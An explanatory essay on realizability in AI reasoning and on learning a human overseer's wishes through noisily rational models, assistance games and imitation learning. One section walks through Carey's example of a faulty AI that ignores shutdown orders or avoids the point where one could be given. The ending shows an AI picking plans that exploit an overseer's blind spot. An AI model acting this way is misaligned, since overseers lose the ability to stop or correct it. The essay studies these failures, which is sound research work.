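Logical induction sets a lower standard, requiring only that no bettor who relies on quick calculations can win an unlimited amount from the agent while risking a limited amount. As adamShimi points out, this guarantee doesn't depend on the true probability distribution. Logical induction therefore offers a way to reason well without having the truth in the prior, but it doesn't show that the prior contains the truth.

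### Finding the agent in the universe

Even with unlimited computing power, a program that generates the universe doesn't forecast anything until someone specifies the agent's location in that universe. Hutter illustrates this with a theory that consists of a one-line program, which writes the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on one after another. The string contains every finite sequence of binary digits, including a complete record of any finite universe. But specifying a particular record's position in the string generally takes about as many digits as the record itself.

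Hutter therefore adds the length of a second program, which extracts the observer's data from the universe. He estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits is tiny compared with 16,000.

Kosoy thinks the rest of the second program is far longer. She told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the laws of physics alone are not a valid hypothesis for an agent in the usual setting, because they describe quantum fields and the agent sees pixels. The hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" to translate quantum fields into pixels, and she calls this translation extremely complex. Hutter says a complete theory must specify the observer's powers of perception, but his 111 bits don't include them.

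Suppose the bridge rules take ten million bits, or a little over a megabyte. The cap on the agent's loss then rises to about ten million bits, as much data as the million-pixel camera records in ten frames. That loss would be small over the agent's lifetime, so bridge rules don't by themselves make a prior non-realizable.

Short physical laws affect which wrong hypotheses the agent takes seriously. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. The agent may then consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. This exception takes few extra bits to describe in terms of pixels, but it is absurd as physics because it makes the laws of the universe depend on one camera. A prior can contain the true world and still give this hypothesis far too much weight.

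Kosoy instead has the hypotheses describe the universe from outside. The agent knows its own source code, so it looks for places in each hypothetical universe where that code is running and expects to see the inputs the code receives there. Her approach removes the bridge rules from the hypotheses, but the agent still has to work out what a universe is computing, and for exact physical laws this would take far more computation than the agent has.

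### Branches and copies

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. The law covers all the branches, so the agent also has to specify which one it is in. Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, with quantum probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the agent weights the branches by these probabilities, it needs 0.15 bits to specify the likely outcome and 3.3 bits to specify the unlikely one, or 0.47 bits on average. Someone who believes that only one outcome happens, by chance, needs the same number of bits. An agent that weighted both branches equally would need one bit every time. The hypothesis therefore has to include the weights, but once it does, branching requires no extra bits.

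Copying is harder to handle. In a version of Kosoy's example, a population of robots all run the same program in a world that can duplicate them. Each robot presses a button that shows red or blue with equal probability. It then chooses whether to copy every robot that just saw red or every robot that just saw blue. The copies keep the original's memories.

If the robots always choose the first action, each round ends with two red robots for every blue one, so a typical robot remembers seeing red about two thirds of the time. If they always choose the second, a typical robot remembers seeing red one third of the time. In the usual setting, a hypothesis must give the probability of red from past events alone. But how often a typical robot remembers red depends on what the robots do after the button lights up. So no single hypothesis of this kind fits both policies, even though this world's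 rules can be written in three sentences.

A robot that always makes the same choice could learn the right frequency for that choice, but it couldn't use the hypothesis to compare the two policies. The agent in counterfactual mugging had a similar difficulty. A defender of ordinary Bayesian reasoning could reply that the button shows red half the time, so the robot should keep forecasting 1/2. Whether the usual setting fails here therefore depends on whether a forecast should match how often events happen in the world or how often they appear in a typical robot's memory. Kosoy assumes the second. Quantum branching doesn't raise this problem, because the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one.

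### Laws that skip the details

Astronomers forecast eclipses centuries ahead without simulating atoms, using laws that leave out nearly everything about the Moon except its mass, position and velocity. Defenders of the objection can therefore concede that nobody will ever run the exact law, but argue that the exact law is why there are approximate laws that take little computation. If so, an agent can do well with the approximate laws.

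The Game of Life shows the limits of this reply. A glider is a pattern of five black cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. On an otherwise empty grid, we can easily work out that it will have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps. Without such a shortcut, the calculation is enormous. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the further ahead we predict, the more surrounding cells we need to know. The color of one cell four million steps from now can depend on a square of about 6 × 10^13 cells today.

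Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, looks just as simple, but it grows into a large, irregular pattern, throws off several gliders, and settles down only after 1,103 steps. People found this out by running it, and nobody knows a formula that gives the result directly. Some patterns have no good shortcut. Patterns in the grid can run any program, so a fast way to predict every pattern would be a fast way to get the result of every program. But computer scientists have proved, by another diagonal argument, that some programs solve problems that no program can solve much faster.

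A shortcut may also apply only some of the time. The rule "gliders keep moving" holds until a glider hits something. If an agent is certain of the rule, one collision refutes it. If the agent allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision every four steps, it loses about 0.0014 bits for every four steps without a collision and about 10 bits when one happens. Hutter compares approximate theories in much the same way, by adding the length of each theory to the length of a table of its errors.

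Two approximate laws can also contradict each other. A block of four black cells stays where it is forever if nothing touches it. When a glider reaches a block, one law implies that the glider keeps moving and the other implies that the block stays put, and they can't both be right. Hutter argues from such conflicts that we need a single fundamental theory, with all the others as approximations to it. An agent that knows the exact rule can apply it to a small patch of grid around the collision for a few dozen steps, then go back to the approximate laws. MIRI points out that standard probability theory doesn't adequately explain when to switch between levels like this, or how to translate between models that contradict each other.

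Lewandowski and colleagues conclude, less optimistically, from the same kind of world that an agent should never settle on a fixed solution. This is plausible for an agent surrounded by patterns like the R-pentomino. But not every approximate law needs constant revision, because an agent that has learned how gliders move on an empty grid has nothing more to learn about them.

### What "realizable" would have to mean

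If physics is computable and a designer writes the physical law into an agent's prior, that prior can be realizable in the formal sense. But a commenter on MIRI's post observed that most theories of rational belief take the standpoint of an evaluator outside the universe, and have almost no content for an agent inside it. The formal definition of realizability has this weakness, because an outside evaluator can say that the agent's mixture would forecast well, but the agent can't compute the mixture's forecasts.

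For the agent's purposes, a useful definition of a prior that contains the true world has to take the agent's computing budget into account. It could require the prior to include a hypothesis that gives the true probabilities and whose forecasts the agent can calculate in time. The exact law of the universe fails this test, and the glider rule passes it only on an empty grid. A weaker definition would require only that no forecaster with the same budget could do noticeably better than the agent's best hypothesis. Treating a cipher's output as coin tosses passes this test, even though the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

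The weaker definition may hold for much of what an agent wants to forecast, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's opinions will merge with those of someone who knows the truth, and Omega could still profit by choosing which questions to ask.

Kosoy took a different approach in an earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*. As adamShimi explains it, the true environment can be hard to compute, as long as it belongs to a set of environments that the agent can describe with little computation. For example, the set might contain every world in which an undisturbed glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, whatever else happens there. If the true world is in the set, the agent will learn to make forecasts that follow the glider rule. A small agent can meet this condition in a world far too big for it to simulate, because the set leaves open everything the agent can't work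 out.

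## A human overseer

Some AI systems are supposed to do what people want, so they have to find out what that is. They can learn this from people's choices, corrections, or demonstrations. To learn from any of these, a system needs hypotheses about the people, who are part of its environment.

### Why choices need a model of the chooser

Suppose Lena is playing chess and moves her queen to a square where her opponent can take it for nothing. If an AI assumes she always plays the best move for her purposes, it has to conclude that she wanted to lose. If it assumes she sometimes overlooks things, it will conclude that she wanted to win and made a mistake. The move fits both explanations, so the AI needs a model of how Lena's wishes lead to her moves.

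The AI can't learn this model from her behavior too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about systems that learn a person's wishes and the model together from the same data and prefer simple combinations. There are always simple combinations that fit the data but get the wishes badly wrong. For example, "Lena wants to win and usually picks the best move she can see" predicts the same moves as "Lena wants to lose and usually picks the worst move she can see for that purpose", and the second explanation is hardly longer. So the designer has to supply some assumption about how people behave.

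### The noisily rational chooser

Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that infers a reward function, a score for each outcome, from what someone does. Its most common assumption about people is that they are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability that the person chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over all the options b)

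Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing a, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose Lena can have soup or salad for lunch, and soup is worth 1 more to her. If β is 1, she chooses soup with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If β is 3, the probability rises to 95%. An AI reverses this calculation. If it sees her choose soup on 73 days out of 100 and assumes β is 1, it infers that soup is worth about 1 more to her.

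This hypothesis class has one member for each possible difference in value, and under every member, each day's lunch is a separate draw with the same odds. Suppose Lena always has soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, and 73 of the 100 days were cold. No member of the class describes her. The AI will settle on a 73% chance of soup every day, infer that she mildly prefers soup, and order it every day, which is wrong 27% of the time. More data will only make it more confident in the 73%.

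A designer could fix this by adding the weather. In the same way, researchers have built models of people who are averse to risk, or who undervalue the future in the inconsistent way that psychologists observe. Skalse and Abate expect such models to keep improving, but think no realistic model will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of building a house in Minecraft, where the AI does not know which finished house the player has in mind. The AI starts with a prior over the possible goals and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the player's actions, using a model of how a person with each goal would behave.

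An assistance game has the advantage that its reward depends on the person's actual goal, whereas training an AI on people's ratings can reward it for fooling them. But the game requires two realizability assumptions, that the prior includes the person's real goal and that the model of how someone with that goal behaves is right.

Even if both are right, the evidence may be weak. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes a case where every action that suits the true goal also suits another one. Suppose Lena can pick a red block or a blue one. She either wants the red one or is happy with either, and the AI thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. She picks the red one. She was certain to do so if she wanted red and had a 1/2 chance of doing so if she didn't care, so the AI's probability that she wants red rises only to 2/3, even if she never makes mistakes.

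If Lena knows how the AI reasons, she can help it by pushing the blue block away. She would not do that if she were alone, so a model of Lena acting alone no longer describes her.

### Imitating a person

An AI can also copy a person without inferring any reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that starts with a prior over the policies the person might be following. At each step it considers every policy whose posterior probability is not too small. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and otherwise asks the person to choose. If it is considering two policies, and one gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 and the other gives it 2/3, the imitator answers yes a third of the time, no a third of the time, and asks the rest of the time.

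The paper's first assumption, labeled "Realizability", is that the person's true policy is in the class. Under this assumption, the imitator asks the person less and less often, and its choices come to match the person's with high probability. Events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge also stay unlikely.

One experiment illustrates this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. Each client wants four features, such as a Michelin star, each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies, including the agent's real one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The theorem guarantees much less than this. For these settings, it caps the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at about 2 × 10^50, but that sum can't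 exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway.

The example also shows what can happen without realizability. Suppose there is only one feature to learn, and the client wants a star exactly half the time, which no policy in the class matches. The first "no" rules out the policy that always answers yes, which leaves 1/3 and 2/3. Each yes from the agent doubles the odds of 2/3 against 1/3, and each no halves them. At first the imitator does well, because it answers yes and no equally often and asks the rest of the time. But the odds wander at random. With the cut-off used in the example, the imitator drops one of the two policies once the yeses and noes differ by 47, which takes about 2,200 answers on average. From then on it never asks, and it gives the client a star either a third or two thirds of the time.

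Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, because no computer model of a person will match that person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the closest policy in its class rarely caused disasters, but they don't prove it.

### Why the real person is outside the class

A class might leave out the real Lena because her brain takes too much computation to simulate. This is Kosoy's general argument applied to people, and it depends on how much computation a brain does.

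Another reason is that the AI can't observe most of what determines Lena's choices, such as her memories and her mood. If she made 1,000 yes-or-no choices a day for 80 years, they would carry at most 29 million bits. Her brain has at least 10^14 connections between neurons, or about three million for each bit. An agent in the Game of Life could treat the cells it can't see as random, and the right distribution was a coin toss for each cell. The AI could also treat the hidden detail in Lena's brain as random, but decades of experience have shaped her brain, and nobody knows the right distribution over the brains she might have.

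Lena may also respond to the AI's model of her. Suppose she notices that the AI orders soup every day once she has picked it twice running. She likes variety, so she picks salad on the second day although she would rather have soup. An AI that ignores this will infer that she likes salad. On AXRP, Kosoy argued that an environment with agents who predict us can't be one of the hypotheses we explicitly consider. This is too strong for Lena, who can't run the AI's program in her head and only follows a rough rule about what it does. She also wants the AI to predict her correctly, unlike the players in matching pennies, so no contradiction has to arise. But the AI still has to know which rule she follows, and that rule may change whenever the AI does.

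Finally, an overseer may use AI tools. If Lena asks a second AI to check the first one's work before she approves it, her approval depends on what the second AI computes, so a hypothesis that predicts her approvals exactly has to model both her brain and the second AI. If the second AI is as large as the first, simulating it along with Lena's brain takes more computation than the first AI has. If the second AI is a copy of the first, predicting Lena requires the first AI to predict a copy of itself, which it could do exactly with something like a reflective oracle.

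### Estimates of the brain's computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second were more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 was under 10%. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that copying a particular brain would take about 10^18 operations per second if the simulation covered every neuron's signals, 10^22 if it also tracked electrical activity inside the cells, and 10^43 if it followed single molecules.

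Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations per second at the reduced precision that AI systems commonly use. By 2024 the company xAI had put 100,000 of them in one data center, for a total of about 10^20 operations per second. In a single conversation, a language model with a trillion parameters would do about 10^14 operations per second if it used each parameter once per word fragment and wrote 50 fragments a second.

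The argument from computing requirements already gives mixed results. By Carlsmith's central figure, a model like this does less computation in a conversation than the person it is talking to, but the data center does 100,000 times more. A large enough training run could include a hypothesis that needs as much computation as a human brain. But Carlsmith's figure is for matching the brain's abilities, and predicting one person's every choice exactly could require much finer detail and far more computation. Still, the brain's requirements stay fixed while machines grow, so this reason for leaving Lena out of the class gets weaker each year.

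Running one hypothesis is still much easier than searching a class of them. With 10^20 operations per second, an AI could run 100,000 brain-sized hypotheses in real time. That is enough to cover every combination of answers to about 16 yes-or-no questions about Lena, and doubling the hardware would add one more question.

More computing power doesn't let the AI learn what Lena's choices don't show. It also doesn't stop her from reacting to the AI, and it may give her more powerful tools.

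### Small errors in the model of the person

*Human irrationality* (2021) is an early study of what happens when an AI's model of a person is nearly right. It simulates a person in a grid who can walk to a nearby reward or a distant one. The person looks only a few steps ahead, so they always take the nearby reward. An AI that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In these simulations, using the wrong model did far more harm than any kind of irrationality did when the AI had the right model.

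Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in an AI's model of a person can lead it to infer a reward very far from the true one. Their theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, they construct a person for whom this happens, even though those actions are the person's most likely ones and the person's behavior differs from the AI's model by as little as one likes in every situation.

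In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. Suppose the AI sees them pick 0.9 once. The noisily rational model favors a θ near 1, meaning they like high numbers. But a real person who likes low numbers might have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is 10^−12 wide, the quirk accounts for less than 0.1% of their choices, so the model is almost perfect. Yet an AI that knew about the quirk would conclude from that one choice that the person likes low numbers.

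Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it puts the quirk exactly where the AI happened to look. They also prove a bound on the error in the inferred reward for people whose behavior changes smoothly with their preferences. Roughly, an option that becomes less popular as some reward rises must not become more popular again as that reward rises further. Under a precise version of this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average error in the model of the person, where c measures how sharply behavior responds to preferences. In the lunch example with β equal to 1, if the true difference in value is between −2 and 2, then c is about 0.1. The expected squared error is then at most about 0.2 when the average model error is 0.01. Some tasks violate the condition, including a simple navigation task in the paper.

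They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning, and on recordings of ten real people trying to land a spacecraft in a video game. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the AI's model of the players moved from ideal play towards their actual behavior, the error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps. The result was encouraging in 2022, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the "true" human policy was a network trained to copy the ten players, so the best of the AI's models matched it exactly.

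Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that the squared error can be tiny even when two reward functions rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Their own measure is zero when the rankings agree and ignores the overall size of the rewards. They prove that, by this measure, no model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, including the noisily rational one, is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the model.

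The lunch example shows why. If soup is worth 0.004 more to Lena, she chooses it 50.1% of the time, and if it is worth 0.004 less, she chooses it 49.9% of the time. A model that is off by a fifth of a percentage point can therefore get her preference backwards. This seems harmless if she hardly cares what she eats, but it matters more if her choices are close to random because the decision is difficult, as it might be with two complicated medical treatments.

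A wrong β is always harmless by this measure, because it scales the AI's estimates of all Lena's rewards by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. The scale could still matter if the AI had to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

The discount rate, which is how much a person values the future compared with the present, is different. Suppose Lena values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's, and the AI assumes 91%. She is offered something that gives her a reward of −89.9 today and 100 tomorrow. To her it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 89.9 = 0.1, so she slightly favors it. The AI can explain this by inferring that tomorrow's reward is 98.9, because 0.91 × 98.9 − 89.9 is also about 0.1. If someone corrects the discount rate to 90% but leaves the inferred rewards alone, the AI will value the offer at about −0.9 and turn it down. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate,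 however small, can lead to a large error in the ranking for some rewards. They prove the same for any error about how actions affect the world.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small error in the discount rate causes only a proportionally small error in the predicted behavior. This is compatible with the pessimistic theorem because they assume that exactly one reward fits the data best and measure errors differently. Their bound can be very loose. With two options, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 90% and 91%, it allows an average error of 4.4, the error of a model that gives a 1.2% chance to something that always happens. Their theorem may therefore guarantee little in practice, and the pessimistic theorem describes what can go wrong for some rewards.

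### An assistant that ignores a shutdown order

An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to obey when they tell it to stop, because the order is evidence that it was about to do something they dislike. Earlier theorems made this precise, but they assumed that the AI reasons from a correct prior and a correct reward function. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.)

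In his example, an AI can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ to the person. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error, which changes the risky action's value to 2 + 52θ. A faulty AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

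There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

In a further stage, the person can order the AI to shut down, which is worth 0. The order may convince the faulty AI that θ is 1, but this only raises its estimate of the risky action's value to 54, so it does not shut down. No order can make it stop, because the true reward function was not in its prior.

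If the designers instead program the AI to obey shutdown orders whatever it believes, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can avoid reaching the stage where the person can give the order, it will. Carey considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working AI shuts itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the AI expects from continuing, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the order leaves the AI slightly worse or better off.

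Another safeguard is for the AI to obey for a trial period and defer to the person permanently if its model predicts their orders badly. Carey shows that this can fail too. Suppose the AI's program treats two different actions, a good one and a bad one, as the same. The person keeps recommending the good one, so the AI's predictions are right every time. After the trial it starts choosing the bad one. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system is wrong. His examples are deliberately simple. They show that a mistake can remove the incentive to obey, but not how often this would happen.

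### Later results with real and changing people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested models of people in a much larger task, a Minecraft game in which an AI helps a player build a house without being told which of more than 10^400 possible houses it is. They compared eight models of the player. Two assumed that players choose nearly the best actions, and one of these was approximately noisily rational. Both predicted real players very badly, with average losses of 12.2 and 6.9 per action when the player was alone. A network trained to copy five people over 18 games had a loss of 1.9. The near-optimal models also built too fast. The noisily rational one had finished 79% of a house after three minutes, while real players had finished 25%. The copying network built too slowly because its small errors accumulated.

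The researchers chose a hybrid model that searches for good actions but starts from what the copying network would do. It predicted players' actions almost as well as the network and built at about the players' speed. They trained an assistant with this model and gave it to real players, who needed significantly fewer actions to build their houses with its help. The players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained only to copy an expert.

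This is good evidence that an approximate model of people can be useful. But the game was an easy test. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior over goals suited them well. A wrongly placed block does little harm and is easy to remove, and the players had no reason to mislead the assistant.

People also change while an AI is learning about them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows that an AI can start with a correct model of a person and end up with a wrong one. Suppose a doctor gives a symptom a weight of 0.2 in her diagnoses, and the AI knows this. The right weight is 0.5, but the AI thinks it is 0.4. As the doctor learns from her patients, her weight moves to 0.5, but the AI expects it to move to 0.4.

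*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an AI can infer by watching someone who is still learning what they like. If the AI assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed choice goes to zero, it can do well by guessing that whatever the person did last is best. But no method can reliably learn how much better one option is than another, because someone who ends up always choosing soup may value it slightly or vastly more than salad.

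If the person instead remains noisily rational as their estimates improve, the AI can also learn how strong their preferences are. It can tell from Lena's occasional salads that she doesn't mind salad much. So an AI can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes, if it knows what kind of mistakes they are.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change in every round, and even lets an adversary who has watched the earlier rounds choose them. It measures the joint regret of the person and the AI, which is roughly how far their reward falls short of a chosen benchmark. This resembles the log-loss guarantee for forecasting, which also holds however the world behaves. But each policy available to the person in the model still maps their current preference to an action, so the model doesn't fit a person whose choice also depends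 on something else, such as their mood.

### When an approximate model is enough

Ordering Lena's lunch doesn't require a complete simulation of her, just as forecasting an eclipse doesn't require simulating the Moon's atoms. Defenders of reward learning can argue that a good enough model of people will lead to good enough conclusions about what they want, and better models to better conclusions. Whether they are right depends on what kinds of errors people make.

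Skalse and Abate show that, under the noisily rational model, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be nearly right exactly when the person behaves as a noisily rational person with slightly different rewards would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a very similar assumption and proves that the inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does. The person's policy still has to be in the model's class, so this allows for someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or more or less random than the AI assumes, but not for other kinds of error, such as looking only a few steps ahead.

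The bound in Hong and colleagues' paper allows other kinds of error, but only if behavior responds smoothly to preferences and the error is small on average in the situations where the AI watched the person. The bound applies to the inferred reward, not to what an AI does with it. Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments will amplify small differences between the inferred reward and the true one.

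Designers could also avoid specifying how people behave. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting examples of people's behavior on tasks where the rewards are known, and training a system to infer rewards directly from behavior. This replaces an assumption about the form of human error with the assumption that people make the same kinds of errors on tasks where the rewards are unknown. That is plausible for choosing lunch, but less so for judging a plan that no human could have written, because there may be no comparable task with known rewards.

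An AI that chooses what to show people also needs their errors to be independent of its choices. Suppose Lena approves 99% of good plans and 1% of bad ones, and the AI thinks a new plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If she approves it, the AI concludes it is good with probability 99%. This is correct if her mistakes are random. But suppose she always misses one kind of flaw, which 1% of bad plans have. If the AI proposes a plan that is either good or has that flaw, she will almost certainly approve it in both cases, so the true probability that it is good stays at about 50%. An AI that searches through enough plans can find one like this without trying to deceive her, and its model of Lena gives it no reason to avoid such plans.
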